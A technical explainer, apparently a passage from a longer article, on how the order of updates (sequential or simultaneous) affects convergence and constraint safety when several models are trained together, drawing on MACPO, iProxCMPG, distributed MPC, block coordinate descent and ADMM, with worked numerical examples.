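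Rosca and colleagues also trained generative adversarial networks, in which a generator makes images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. When one network's gain was exactly the other's loss, alternating updates produced much better images than simultaneous ones. Adding a term to each network's loss to cancel the interaction drift improved simultaneous training until it matched the best score of Adam, a widely used optimizer. This is good evidence that the drift had been harming simultaneous training. With another common generator loss, however, the order made little difference. When the researchers split a digit classifier into two halves that shared one loss, alternating between them made training less stable.

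Momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous move to each new step, makes the order matter more. *Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games* (Feng, Fujii and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to momentum for models with opposed objectives. Momentum multiplies ordinary progress by 1/(1 − β) but multiplies the extra term from alternating by 1/(1 − β)². At the common setting of β = 0.9, the effect of the order is therefore ten times larger relative to progress than without momentum.

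### Which order lowers a shared loss?

If the models share one loss L, putting L in place of g gives the criterion of Zhu and colleagues. For two blocks of parameters with gradients g₁ and g₂,

L(sequential) − L(simultaneous) = η²·g₁ᵀH₁₂g₂ + terms of order η³,

where H₁₂ contains the second derivatives of L that link the two blocks. Twice the product g₁ᵀH₁₂g₂ is called the cross-curvature. If it is negative, a sequential round reaches a lower loss, and if it is positive, a simultaneous round does.

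With more than two blocks, each pair has its own product, and a schedule's effect on the loss includes that product only if one block in the pair uses the other's fresh value. A developer training three models could in principle use fresh values where the product is negative and old ones where it is positive. Any two fully sequential orders reach the same loss up to terms of order η³, because each includes every pair's product once. This holds only for the loss the models jointly minimize, and changing which model goes first can still shift a separate safety constraint by order η².

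The order that improves the shared objective faster may also be less safe. In the two-agent game, the criterion correctly identifies taking turns as the order with the higher reward, 3.0949 against 3.0946 for moving together. But taking turns also violates the safety constraint more, because the extra reward comes from playing action 2 more often.

Zhu and colleagues tested an extended version of the formula, which adds up the effects of earlier rounds, in three settings. The first was an eight-layer network learning to read MNIST digits, with each layer as a block. The second was federated learning with the image classifier ResNet-18, where several clients train shared layers together while each keeps some personal layers. The third was LoRA on the language model T5-base. LoRA freezes the model's original weights and trains pairs of small matrices whose products adjust them. Each run lasted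 500 rounds on a small fixed set of examples, without momentum or random batches.

| Setting | Rounds in which sequential led | Correct predictions | Score for always guessing "sequential" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 46–500 | 98.0% | 91.0% |
| Federated ResNet-18 | 472 of 500, with short breaks | 83.4% | 94.4% |
| LoRA on T5-base | 1–132 and 208–500 | 97.6% | 85.0% |

The formula was good at locating changes in the leading order in the MNIST and LoRA runs, but it did worse than a constant guess in the federated run. Supplying the measured difference in parameters from the previous round raised accuracy to 100.0%, 93.2% and 99.6%. Both versions use gradients and second derivatives measured along the actual runs, so they are more useful for explaining which order led than for helping a developer choose one in advance.

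In separate runs on random batches, sequential updates led early in training and simultaneous updates led later in all three settings. The table doesn't support this as a general rule, because in the MNIST run simultaneous updates led for the first 45 rounds and not after that. The separate runs also differed in more than update order. For example, the sequential federated version made one pass over the data for the personal layers and another for the shared ones, while the simultaneous version made a single pass for both.

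### From one round to a training run

If a run covers a fixed amount of training time, measured as the step size times the number of rounds, halving the step size doubles the number of rounds. Each round then contributes about a quarter of the gap, so the total is about half as large. The two-agent game follows this pattern when both agents start at 0.7 and nothing enforces the limit:

| Schedule | Cost, together | Cost, in turn | Gap |
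|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round, η = 0.01 | 0.5055 | 0.5058 | 0.0002 |
| 10 rounds, η = 0.01 | 0.6824 | 0.6860 | 0.0036 |
| 20 rounds, η = 0.005 | 0.6842 | 0.6860 | 0.0018 |
| 1 round of 10 steps each, η = 0.01 | 0.6561 | 0.6828 | 0.0267 |

For a shared loss, Zhu and colleagues prove that the gap in parameters stays below a constant times η for any fixed training time T. The constant is proportional to (e^(TL) − 1)/L, where L bounds the curvature. With L = 1, this factor is 1.7 at T = 1 and about 22,000 at T = 10. The bound describes the worst case, and the gap may fade if both schedules converge to the same point. In other cases, such as the contest over xy, the gap keeps growing.

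Lengthening each phase widens the gap much faster than adding rounds does. In the last row of the table, each agent takes ten steps while its partner is frozen. The agent's gradient doesn't change during the phase, so the ten steps amount to one step of size 0.1, and the gap is more than a hundred times as large as with a single step. The best responses in the previous section were even larger moves, and their order changed the cost by 0.5.

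Near a safety limit, the importance of the gap between update orders depends on its size relative to the slack, the margin left below the limit. A trainer who estimated the agents' cost from 3,000 plays of the game would have a standard error of about 0.009 and would need about 0.015 of slack to be 95% confident of staying under the limit. That slack is about sixty times the gap that update order produces in a single small step, but smaller than the gap it produces in one round of ten-step phases.

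## Can models update at the same time and still stay within the constraint?

Models can update at the same time and stay within the constraint if something other than turn-taking keeps their combined updates from violating it. In the two-agent game, simultaneous updates broke the limit because both agents used the same slack, and each update was computed as if the other agent would stay at 0.5. A trainer can prevent this by giving each model a fixed share of the slack, limiting how far each model moves in a round, having each model share its planned update in advance and stay close to it, or testing the combined update before adopting it. These methods rule out some policies, slow training or require extra measurements.

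### Fixed shares of the slack

In the two-agent game, the probabilities of playing action 2 must satisfy p₁p₂ ≤ 0.5. Suppose the trainer replaces this limit with two caps, p₁ ≤ 0.7071 and p₂ ≤ 0.7071 (the square root of 0.5). Any pair of probabilities that satisfies both caps also satisfies the original limit. From (0.5, 0.5), both agents gain by playing action 2 more often, so both move to their caps in the first round and stay there. The product p₁p₂ is then 0.5 and the reward is 3.09, compared with 3 when the agents took turns.

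The caps replace the coupled constraint with a separate limit on each model, so update order no longer affects safety. But they also rule out many safe pairs, such as (1, 0.5). About 85% of all possible pairs satisfy the original limit, while only 50% satisfy the caps.

The choice of caps also affects the reward. Caps of 1 and 0.5 are just as safe, but they lead the agents to (1, 0.5) and a reward of 3. Equal caps give a higher reward because the best feasible policy happens to have both agents at 0.7071. A trainer wouldn't usually know that in advance.

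When the limit applies to a sum, each of n models can receive 1/n of the slack. The three agents with 30 spare tool calls would get 10 each. If one of them needs no extra calls, its 10 go unused even if the others could use them.

For the generator and monitor, a trainer could split the 2% limit on missed harm by letting the generator write harmful text on at most 12.5% of prompts and letting the monitor miss at most 16% of it. But the miss rate depends on what the generator writes, so a monitor that misses 16% of harmful outputs now may miss more after the generator updates. The constraint is separable only if the monitor stays within its cap for every generator that the 12.5% cap permits, and testing it against the current generator alone doesn't show that.

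### Trust regions

A trust region caps how far a policy may move in one update, usually by limiting the KL divergence between the old and new versions. In the two-agent game, such a cap can keep the joint cost within its limit. If both agents start at 0.5 and raise their probabilities by r, the cost rises from 0.25 to 0.25 + r + r², where the r² term appears because both agents moved. Keeping the cost at or below 0.5 requires r ≤ 0.207. Leaving out the r² term would allow r = 0.25, and the cost would reach 0.5625.

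*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) introduced MACPO, a method that uses trust regions to keep teams of agents within safety limits. MACPO extends HATRPO, which Kuba and colleagues had developed earlier that year for teams without safety constraints.

HATRPO updates agents in turn because of an identity about advantages. The advantage of an action is how much more reward it brings than the policy's average in the same state. For n agents, the advantage of a joint action splits into

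A(a₁, …, aₙ) = A₁(a₁) + A₂(a₁, a₂) + … + Aₙ(a₁, …, aₙ),

where Aⱼ is the gain from agent j's action, given the actions of the agents before it. In the two-agent game at (0.5, 0.5), the average reward is 2.75. If agent 1 plays action 2, the expected reward rises to 3, a gain of 0.25. If agent 2 then plays action 2 as well, the reward rises to 4, a further gain of 1. The gains add up to 1.25, the full difference between 4 and 2.75. If each agent had calculated its gain against the other's old policy, each would have found 0.25, and the sum of 0.5 would have missed most of the effect.

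In HATRPO, each agent maximizes its own term given its predecessors' new policies, minus a penalty for changing its policy. Keeping the current policy always scores zero, so no agent has to accept a negative score, and the team's reward can't fall. This argument fails if the agents update together, because the quantities they maximize no longer add up to the team's gain. For example, if the two agents start at (0.5, 0.1), the reward is 2.55. Agent 1 would gain by dropping to 0, and agent 2 by rising to 1. If both move at once, the cost falls to zero, but the reward also falls, to 2. If agent 1 moves first, the reward rises to 2.9, and agent 2 then gains by dropping to 0, which raises the reward to 3. A trust region would allow only much smaller moves, which would make such losses smaller and less likely.

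### The cost bound in MACPO

In the games that Gu and colleagues studied, each agent has its own costs, which depend on the state and on that agent's own action. Agents can still harm one another by changing the states that come later, as when a car runs a red light and causes a hazard further down the road. If Jᵢ is agent i's expected total cost, the paper proves that

new Jᵢ ≤ old Jᵢ + Lᵢ + νᵢ·(D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ).

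Here Lᵢ estimates the effect of agent i's new choices in the states the old team visited. Dₕ is the largest KL divergence, over all states, between agent h's old and new policies. The factor νᵢ is 4γ·Mᵢ/(1 − γ)². In this formula, γ is the discount factor, the weight given to each step relative to the one before, and Mᵢ is the largest absolute value of the cost advantage.

Each round, the algorithm puts the agents in a random order. An agent may adopt a new policy only if its own cost bound stays within its limit, after counting the KL divergence that earlier agents have used. The update must also fit within the slack that every other agent has left. Suppose all the agents are 0.2 below their limits, ν is 10 for each, and the L terms are zero. The team's KL divergence can then total at most 0.02. If the first agent uses 0.012, the others have 0.008 between them. If two agents are exactly at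 their limits, no agent can update, so the team stays safe but can't improve.

The proof that reward never falls requires agents to update one at a time, but the cost bound needs only a cap on the total policy change, because Lᵢ doesn't depend on any other agent's new policy. With four agents in the example above, the trainer could give each a KL allowance of 0.005 before the round starts. Each agent could then check its own cost bound without knowing what the others had chosen, so all four could update at once. This is an inference from the lemma, and MACPO itself updates agents one at a time. Gu and colleagues make a closely related point, that agents making small enough changes need to consider only their own costs. Updating simultaneously would give up the guarantee about reward, and any allowance an agent didn't use would be lost.

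The bound doesn't carry over directly to a generator and a monitor, because missed harm depends on what both models do at once. The two-agent game has the same kind of joint cost and lasts a single step, so γ and therefore ν would be zero. Under the bound, the agents could then ignore each other's moves, which is how they broke the limit.

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, could fill this gap. If the KL divergence between two generators is D, the probability of any event, including missed harm, differs between them by at most √(D/2). Suppose the limit on missed harm is 2%. The trainer could require the new monitor to keep the missed-harm rate at or below 1.75% on the old generator's outputs, and restrict the generator's update so that it adds at most 0.25 percentage points. Both models could then update at the same time and stay within the limit.

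Updating the models at the same time while staying within the constraint requires very small steps. The generator's KL divergence, measured over whole replies, could be at most 0.0000125 per round. A cap of 0.0065, the value Gu and colleagues used for most of their simulated robots, would let the missed-harm rate change by up to 5.7 percentage points.

### MACPO in practice

Gu and colleagues tested MACPO on simulated robots in which different agents control different parts of the body. Some robots walked along a corridor and incurred a cost of 1 for every step on which they toppled or came within 1.8 metres of a wall. Others ran near moving bombs or used two arms to put a peg in a hole. Over five random seeds, MACPO quickly brought costs within the limits and kept them there, even when it started from unsafe policies. MAPPO-Lagrangian, a variant from the same paper that uses adjustable penalties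 instead of hard constraints, did the same and generally earned more reward.

MAPPO, IPPO and HAPPO, which have no safety constraints, mostly broke the limits. HAPPO, a simpler relative of HATRPO, also updates its agents in turn, so updating in turn was not enough by itself to keep the agents safe. No method earned more reward than HAPPO on any task. The experiments did not compare MACPO with a version that updates all agents simultaneously.

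The neural-network version of MACPO departs from the theorem in several ways. It limits the average KL divergence instead of the largest over all states, and it replaces the cost functions with linear approximations. If an update lands outside the limit, a recovery step moves the agent back towards safety.

The most important change for update order is that each agent's cost check no longer counts the KL divergence from earlier agents' updates. The check uses the old team's cost, the agent's own new policy and a fixed radius, so the agents could all run their checks at the same time, and taking turns directly affects only how they pursue reward.

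The original check would have been too strict to use. The experiments set γ to 0.99, which makes ν 39,600 times the largest cost advantage. If that advantage were 1, a slack of 1 would allow the team a total KL divergence of about 0.000025. The usual radius for a single agent was about 260 times larger. The robots' good safety record is therefore evidence for the practical method, but the theorem doesn't explain it.

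### Charging movement against the slack

iProxCMPG, the algorithm of Jordan and colleagues that needs no turns, also restricts movement, but it treats the team's move as a whole. In each round, it looks for a joint policy π that maximizes

Φ(π) − ‖π − πₖ‖²/(2η)

subject to

g(π) + ‖π − πₖ‖²/(2η) + β ≤ d.

Here πₖ is the current joint policy, Φ is the potential that all the agents' rewards follow, η controls the step length and β is a small safety margin. The step is called "proximal" because it penalizes the squared distance from πₖ. The same distance tightens the constraint, so a longer move has to leave more slack. When η is small enough, the problem is convex and gradient methods can solve it, even though the original feasible set may not be convex.

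In the two-agent game, with η = 1/6 and β = 0, exact solutions take both agents from 0.5 to 0.631, then 0.691, then 0.706. The cost rises from 0.25 to 0.398, then 0.478, then 0.499, approaching the limit without crossing it.

The agents don't know the potential or one another's policies, so they approximate each proximal step with many small gradient steps, which they all take at the same time. Before each gradient step, they estimate the cost from sampled play. Under a rule called a switching gradient, every agent then updates its policy to increase its own reward if the cost is below a threshold, or to reduce the cost if it is above. Each agent can compute its part alone because, in a potential game, the gradient of its own reward with respect to its own policy equals that of the potential.

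This works only if all the agents share one cost. If their costs differed, some agents might pursue reward while others tried to correct a violation. Jordan and colleagues leave that case for future work. A missed-harm rate would meet this requirement because a generator and a monitor could share it, but if the two models have unrelated rewards, they may not have a potential.

Agents that update at the same time still need some coordination. They must all run the same algorithm, and at the end of each round they must use a shared random number to select the same one of their recent small steps. The team must also start with some slack in the constraint.

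The safety guarantee is weaker than per-step safety. It keeps the expected cost within the limit at the end of each round, but policies from the small steps within a round can exceed the limit, and the agents have to run those policies to collect data. Learning is also slower. The bound on the number of samples needed to find a policy from which no agent can gain more than ε grows as 1/ε⁷, compared with 1/ε⁵ for the turn-taking algorithm CA-CMPG, so halving ε multiplies it by 128 instead of 32.

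In one simulation, factories chose between clean, low-volume production and dirty, high-volume production, and had to meet a minimum total output. With two, four or eight factories, the algorithm settled at an equilibrium that approximately met the requirement. In a simulated energy market, sellers kept within a supply limit on average.

### Staying near an announced plan

Control engineers face a similar problem with groups of vehicles. A model predictive controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first and plans again. When each vehicle plans its own route, the rule against collisions is a coupled constraint. Wiltz, Chen and Dimarogonas (2022), in *A Consistency Constraint-Based Approach to Coupled State Constraints*, explain that most methods for such constraints have vehicles plan one after another, which is slow when each has many neighbours. In an earlier method that let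 vehicles plan in parallel, each one announced a reference path and stayed near it, but the path could never change. Wiltz and colleagues let vehicles improve their reference paths at every step.

The promise to stay near the path is called a consistency constraint. For vehicle i, it takes the form

xᵢ ∈ rᵢ + Cᵢ,

where xᵢ is the planned position, rᵢ is the reference position at that time and Cᵢ is a small region around zero. The regions must be small enough that every combination of positions inside them satisfies the collision rule. For example, suppose two drones must stay at least 2 metres apart and their reference positions are 5 metres apart. If each drone stays within 1.5 metres of its reference, they can't come closer than 2 metres. Each can therefore plan without knowing the other's new plan. In effect, the drones have fixed shares of the slack that move along with their paths.

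Each vehicle proposes its latest plan as its new reference. It can't know whether its neighbours will adopt their own new plans or keep their old references, so it tests its proposal against both possibilities. In a later paper, *Parallelized Robust Distributed Model Predictive Control*, Wiltz and colleagues prove that all vehicles can run this test at the same time. A vehicle adopts its new reference only if it passes against every combination of its neighbours' old and new references, so the result is safe whatever the neighbours decide. Otherwise, it keeps its old reference. This version also handles wind and other bounded disturbances by leaving room for the largest error they can cause. If the vehicles start with feasible plans, each one will always have at least one feasible plan.

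The regions are practical for vehicles because engineers can calculate how quickly distances change as the vehicles move. A trainer has no comparable way to check every language model near an announced version, and testing a few wouldn't rule out a dangerous one. The test against old and new plans is easier to apply because it involves only specific versions of each model.

### Testing the combined step

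In the earlier example of the generator and monitor, either model's change alone would have kept the missed-harm rate within the 2% limit, but both together would have raised it to 2.7%. The parallel test checks each model's update against the other model's new version, so both updates fail and both models keep their old parameters. If the models had taken turns, one of them could have changed.

The number of combinations in the parallel test also grows quickly as models are added. With ten models under one shared limit, each model would have to pass against 512 combinations of its partners' old and new versions.

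A trainer who controls all the models needs to test only the combined update they intend to use. If it fails, the trainer can shrink it and try again. In the two-agent game, the agents propose to move from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1). The full step and a half step both exceed the limit. A quarter step brings the agents to (0.625, 0.625), where the cost of 0.391 is within the limit, so the trainer accepts it. The table compares this procedure with the others, all starting from (0.5, 0.5).

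| Method | Cost after round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Reward after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 3.00 |
| Together, with caps of 0.7071 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 3.09 |
| Together, with exact proximal steps | 0.398 | 0.478 | 0.499 | 3.08 |
| Together, halving the step until it passes | 0.391 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 3.05 |

Halving the step is safe because, as in checked turn-taking, the trainer uses a new pair of models only after it passes the check. This works for any joint cost and doesn't require a potential or a bound on how the models interact. If the cost varies smoothly and the current pair is below the limit, a small enough step will always pass. If the pair is at the limit, even a tiny combined step may fail, and the trainer may have to change one model at a time.

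Testing takes the most resources. The three rounds in the table took nine tests, so at 3,000 prompts per test, a generator and monitor would need 27,000 evaluations to make three moves. Retrying until a step passes also gives a step that violates the constraint more chances to pass on a lucky sample, so each test has to be stricter.

### Recent systems

Researchers were still using both sequential and simultaneous updates in 2026. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) updates all agents at once through a single shared network. It addresses safety violations that involve a whole team, as when three robots push a package into an obstacle. Penalizing all three equally can leave them deadlocked, because it discourages even the robots that were pushing the right way. SafeDiSTL uses a differentiable simulator to calculate how strongly each robot's actions affected the safety margin, and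 divides responsibility in proportion. It does this after a violation instead of dividing the slack among the robots beforehand. An adjustable penalty then discourages further violations but does not guarantee that the constraint holds during training.

With one obstacle in the way, SafeDiSTL's robots delivered the package without touching the obstacle in 35.6% of trials, compared with 7.0% for MAPPO-Lagrangian and 0.0% for MACPO, which both update their agents in turn. The comparison doesn't show that updating together is better, because SafeDiSTL also measures and divides the cost differently. When Zheng and colleagues kept the shared network but divided the cost equally, the success rate fell to between 0.0% and 5.6%, so the way SafeDiSTL divides the cost probably explains much of the gain. In a traffic task, though, one version with equal division completed more trips and overloaded the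 road network almost as rarely. The constraint was also far from a hard limit, since only 17.4% of SafeDiSTL's trials with three obstacles avoided a violation.

*TRIDENT* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept sequential updates for teams of drones that process data for rescue workers. Each drone updates within a trust region, using the new policies of the drones that updated before it. If the team exceeds a cost limit, a recovery step reduces the cost. The theoretical guarantee still permits violations during training. The total violation over K updates can grow in proportion to √K, so the average violation per update shrinks as K grows, but individual updates can be unsafe.

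Meng and colleagues also tested update order directly by removing one component at a time and averaging the results over ten seeds. Without sequential updates, the sum of two violation rates rose from 1.4% to 3.7%, and the reward fell slightly, from −4.68 to −4.81. Removing the trust region but keeping sequential updates raised the sum to 7.5%. In this system, limiting the size of each update prevented more violations than updating the models in turn did.

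## What do block coordinate descent and splitting methods prove about order?

When models share one objective and take turns minimizing it exactly, the loss never rises. If they all minimize it at once, the loss can rise in every round. When a constraint links the models, two models that take turns still converge under standard assumptions, but three can diverge. These results come from block coordinate descent, which minimizes a function over one group of variables (a block) at a time, and from splitting methods, which break a constrained problem into smaller ones. Here, each model's parameters form one block.

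### Why taking turns never raises a shared loss

Let f(x, y) be the shared loss of two models with parameters x and y. The first update replaces x with x′, the value that minimizes the loss while y stays fixed. The old x was a candidate, so f(x′, y) can't be higher than f(x, y). The second update then minimizes over y with x′ fixed, so it can't raise the loss either. If both updates use the other model's old parameters instead, the same argument shows that neither f(x′, y) nor f(x, y′) is higher than f(x, y), but it doesn't limit f(x′, y′), the loss after both updates.

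Suppose three models each control one number and share the loss

f = ½(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²) + 0.6(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃).

The matrix of this quadratic has ones on the diagonal and 0.6 everywhere else. The loss is lowest at (0, 0, 0), and each model's best response is −0.6 times the sum of the other two numbers. Simultaneous updates from (1, 1, 1) take every model's number to −1.2, then to 1.44, and the loss grows by 44% each round. Sequential updates from the same start take the numbers to (−1.2, 0.12, 0.648) after the first round and then towards zero.

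| Round | Loss, together | Loss, in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| 1 | 4.75 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 6.84 | 0.084 |
| 3 | 9.85 | 0.015 |

Simultaneous updates fail because each model corrects the whole error by itself, so the three together overcorrect. Each simultaneous round multiplies the three numbers by a matrix with zeros on the diagonal and −0.6 elsewhere. The process converges from every start only if all the matrix's eigenvalues lie strictly between −1 and 1, but they are −1.2, 0.6 and 0.6.

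With two models, the eigenvalues are −0.6 and 0.6, so simultaneous and sequential updates both converge. One sequential round multiplies the error by 0.36, the same reduction as two simultaneous rounds. With n models and a positive coupling c in place of 0.6, the eigenvalue largest in magnitude is −(n − 1)c. Simultaneous updates diverge once c exceeds 0.5 for three models, or about 0.11 for ten, even though the loss has a single minimum for any c below 1.

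Smaller steps remove the problem when the loss f is convex, or bowl-shaped. If each of n models moves only 1/n of the way to its best response, the new point is the average of the n points the models would have reached by moving alone. None of those points has a higher loss than the start. Because f is convex, the loss at their average can't exceed the average of their losses, so the combined step doesn't raise the loss either.

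Simultaneous gradient steps on a shared loss are gradient descent on all the parameters together. Xu (2016), in *Hybrid Jacobian and Gauss-Seidel proximal block coordinate update methods*, notes that they have the same convergence guarantee, provided no constraint links the blocks. In the three-model example, simultaneous gradient steps converge for step sizes below 0.91, and sequential steps converge for step sizes below 2. A trainer who already uses small steps may gain little from updating the models in turn.

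### Coordination and potential games

Simultaneous updates can fail with only two models when the models choose between separate options. Suppose a generator and a monitor each choose report format A or B, and both score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The generator starts with A and the monitor with B. If they update at the same time, each switches to the other's old format, so they still don't match, and they keep swapping forever. If the generator switches first, both have B and neither has a reason to change. A monitor that can read only its own current format would miss every report throughout the simultaneous run.

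The shared score is a potential, the kind of function that the turn-taking algorithm of Alatur and colleagues relies on. If players take turns and move only when they gain, every move raises the potential, so they never return to an earlier combination of strategies. If there are finitely many combinations, the players must eventually stop, and they stop only at a Nash equilibrium. This guarantee doesn't extend to two players moving at once, because the definition of a potential covers only changes by one player.

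A similar result holds for continuous parameters. Xu and Yin, in *A Block Coordinate Descent Method for Regularized Multi-Convex Optimization*, study losses that are convex in each block but not overall. They show that, under certain conditions, every limit point of block coordinate descent is a Nash equilibrium. As in the earlier two-agent game, this equilibrium may be worse than the best joint choice.

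### When turn-taking reaches a stationary point

A loss that never rises can still level off at a bad value. Tseng (2001), in *Convergence of a Block Coordinate Descent Method for Nondifferentiable Minimization*, gives conditions under which turn-taking leads to a stationary point, where no small move in any direction lowers the loss to first order. He writes the loss as

f(x₁, …, x_N) = f₀(x₁, …, x_N) + f₁(x₁) + … + f_N(x_N).

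Only the term f₀ may link the models, and it must be smooth. The other terms may have kinks or jumps, but each involves only one model. A hard limit on one model can be one of these terms because it amounts to an infinite loss outside the limit. The theorem therefore allows separable constraints but not coupled ones.

The loss must also be continuous on the set of points where it is no higher than at the start, and that set must be closed and bounded. Finally, every model except the first and last in the order must have at most one best response to any setting of the others. With only two models, none comes between the first and last, so this condition always holds. Tseng also gives an alternative condition, based on a weak form of convexity in pairs of models.

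The proof shows why ties are a problem. The loss never rises and can't fall without limit, so the improvement per update shrinks to zero. Near a limit point, each model's update therefore leaves the loss almost unchanged. A model with a single best response must already be there, but a model with several tied best responses can switch between them without changing the loss, and each switch changes the problem for the next model.

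This failure does not occur with two models. At a limit point, the model that was just updated is at a best response, and the other model's next update can't lower the loss, so that model is at a best response too. In *On the convergence of the block nonlinear Gauss-Seidel method under convex constraints*, Grippo and Sciandrone (2000) found the same distinction between two blocks and three or more for separable convex constraints. Their result for two blocks needs no condition beyond the existence of limit points, but they add one for three or more.

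These theorems complicate the earlier case for checking every update against a joint limit. The check keeps each pair of models safe at every step, but it also adds a jump that depends on several models at once. Tseng's theorem excludes such jumps, so the trainer loses the guarantee of reaching a stationary point, and turn-taking could stall at a shared limit.

Putting safety into the loss as a penalty has the opposite effect. Missed harm can rise even though the total loss never does. Suppose the shared loss is the task loss plus ten times the missed-harm rate. A move that raises missed harm from 1.5% to 2.5% adds 0.1 to the penalty, so the total still falls if the task loss drops by more than 0.1.

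### Powell's cycle

With three models, turn-taking can lower the loss at every move and still go round in circles. The mathematician M. J. D. Powell published the standard example in 1973, and the three-player cycle of Facchinei and colleagues is an adaptation of it. Powell's function is

f = −xy − yz − zx + p(x) + p(y) + p(z),

where p is zero for numbers between −1 and 1, and p(x) = (|x| − 1)² outside that range. With y and z fixed, the best x has size 1 + |y + z|/2 and the same sign as y + z. If y + z is exactly zero, every x between −1 and 1 ties.

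From (−1.64, 1.32, −1.16), the updates in turn are:

- x moves to 1.08, y to −1.04 and z to 1.02.
- x moves to −1.01, y to 1.005 and z to −1.0025.

After these two rounds, all three signs are back to their starting values, and each number's distance from 1 or −1 is a 64th of what it was. The path approaches a loop through six corners of a cube. The loss falls from 2.33 to 1.49, 1.20 and 1.09 in the first round and then approaches 1, although the loss at (1, 1, 1) is −3. At each corner of the loop, one model could lower the loss steeply, but another model always updates first, which removes the slope.

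As Tseng points out, Powell's function is convex in each variable separately, so such convexity isn't enough to prevent cycling. Simultaneous updates do better on this function. From the same start, they raise the loss to 3.05 in the first round, then lower it to −5.63, with all three variables negative. If the variables must stay between −10 and 10, as in the version by Facchinei and colleagues, the simultaneous path ends at (−10, −10, −10), where the loss is lowest. Neither order is better for every shared loss, though, and the format game shows that simultaneous updating doesn't always prevent cycling.

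### Coupled constraints and ADMM

The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) avoids stalling at a coupled constraint by letting the models break it during training, at a price that adjusts as they go. It solves problems of the form

minimize θ₁(x₁) + θ₂(x₂) subject to A₁x₁ + A₂x₂ = b,

where each model has its own loss θ and the matrices A₁ and A₂ describe how the models' parameters enter the constraint. If r = A₁x₁ + A₂x₂ − b is the violation, ADMM works with the function

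L = θ₁(x₁) + θ₂(x₂) − λᵀr + (β/2)‖r‖².

Here λ is the price of the violation and β > 0 sets the strength of an extra penalty. Each round has three steps:

1. Choose x₁ to minimize L, using the old x₂ and λ.
2. Choose x₂ to minimize L, using the new x₁.
3. Replace λ with λ − βr, using the new x₁ and x₂.

A safety limit is usually an inequality, such as missed harm of at most 2%. ADMM can handle one by adding a slack variable for the unused part of the limit, which turns the inequality into an equation. But the slack variable is a third block unless the trainer updates it jointly with one of the models, and the number of blocks matters a great deal.

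Suppose two models must use the same threshold. Their losses are ½x₁² and ½(x₂ − 2)², so the first is lowest at 0, the second is lowest at 2, and the best shared value is 1. Both thresholds start at 0, with λ = 0 and β = 2. The right-hand column adds a penalty for movement, explained below.

| Round | In turn: (x₁, x₂) | Together | Together, with a movement penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
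| 1 | (0, 0.67) | (0, 0.67) | (0, 0.40) |
| 2 | (0.89, 0.81) | (0.89, 0.22) | (0.32, 0.40) |
| 3 | (0.94, 0.90) | (0.15, 1.26) | (0.48, 0.50) |
| 4 | (0.97, 0.94) | (1.58, 0.02) | (0.59, 0.59) |

The models converge if they take turns, but if they update together, their disagreement eventually grows by about 46% a round. Lowering β below 1 would make simultaneous updates converge in this example. Two models that take turns don't need this tuning, because two-block ADMM converges for convex losses from any start and with any positive β, as Lin, Ma and Zhang (2017) recount in *Global Convergence of Unmodified 3-Block ADMM*.

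Deng, Lai and colleagues (2013), in *Parallel Multi-Block ADMM with o(1/k) Convergence*, warn that the simultaneous version can diverge even with two blocks. They prove that it converges if the constraint matrices have full column rank and are nearly orthogonal to one another, so the models' contributions to the constraint barely overlap.

### Three models taking turns can diverge

For years, users of ADMM applied the same steps to three or more blocks without knowing whether they always converged. Chen, He and colleagues (2013), in *The Direct Extension of ADMM for Multi-block Convex Minimization Problems*, settled the question with a counterexample. Three models control one number each, have no losses of their own and must satisfy three equations:

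x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 0
x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ = 0
x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ = 0.

The only solution is (0, 0, 0). Each round of ADMM multiplies the current values by a fixed matrix whose two largest eigenvalues, 0.9836 ± 0.2984i, have magnitude 1.028. A typical error therefore spirals outwards and doubles about every 25 rounds. The same divergence occurs for every positive β.

Giving each model its own strongly convex loss, 0.05xᵢ², reduced the growth to 0.87% a round at β = 1 but didn't stop it. Taking smaller steps in λ doesn't always prevent divergence either. Chen and colleagues constructed similar equations on which ADMM diverged even when they made the λ step 100 million times smaller.

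The method does converge if any two of the three constraint matrices are orthogonal. For example, if A₁ and A₂ are orthogonal, x₁ and x₂ don't affect each other's updates, so they behave as one block and the two-block theorem applies. A developer with three models could look for this structure, which may hold when two of the models interact with the third but not with each other.

The counterexample is not rare. In simulations from *On the Efficiency of Random Permutation for ADMM and Coordinate Descent* (Sun, Luo and Ye, 2018), updating blocks in a fixed order diverged with probability 1 for many random distributions of the data. Sun and colleagues add that researchers could easily miss this if they tested only normally distributed data.

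The choice between sequential orders can also determine whether a method converges. *Semidefinite Programming Approach for the Quadratic Assignment Problem with a Sparse Graph* (Bravo Ferreira, Khoo and Singer, 2017) applies three-block ADMM to a relaxed version of a matching problem, pairing the nodes of two networks so that their connections line up. On two standard test problems, with 2,000 iterations each, ADMM failed to converge when it updated the blocks in the order 1-2-3. With the order 1-3-2, it converged about as well as an algorithm that is proven to converge and updates block 2 twice, in the order 1-2-3-2. The earlier finding that all sequential orders give nearly the same loss doesn't apply here, because it covers only small gradient steps, whereas ADMM fully minimizes over each block and also updates a multiplier for the constraints.

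### Repairs

The most direct repair for simultaneous updates is to give each model its own proximal term, the charge for movement that iProxCMPG applies to the whole team. Deng and colleagues call the resulting method Proximal Jacobian ADMM. Model i minimizes its part of L plus

½(xᵢ − xᵢᵏ)ᵀPᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢᵏ),

where xᵢᵏ is its old value and the matrix Pᵢ sets the charge. A damping factor can also shorten the price step. With suitable charges and damping, any number of models can update at once and still converge, at a rate faster than 1/k after k rounds. In the threshold example, charging each model the square of the distance it moves turns divergence into convergence. The disagreement shrinks by 80% a round after the first, but the models approach the best compromise more slowly than when they take turns.

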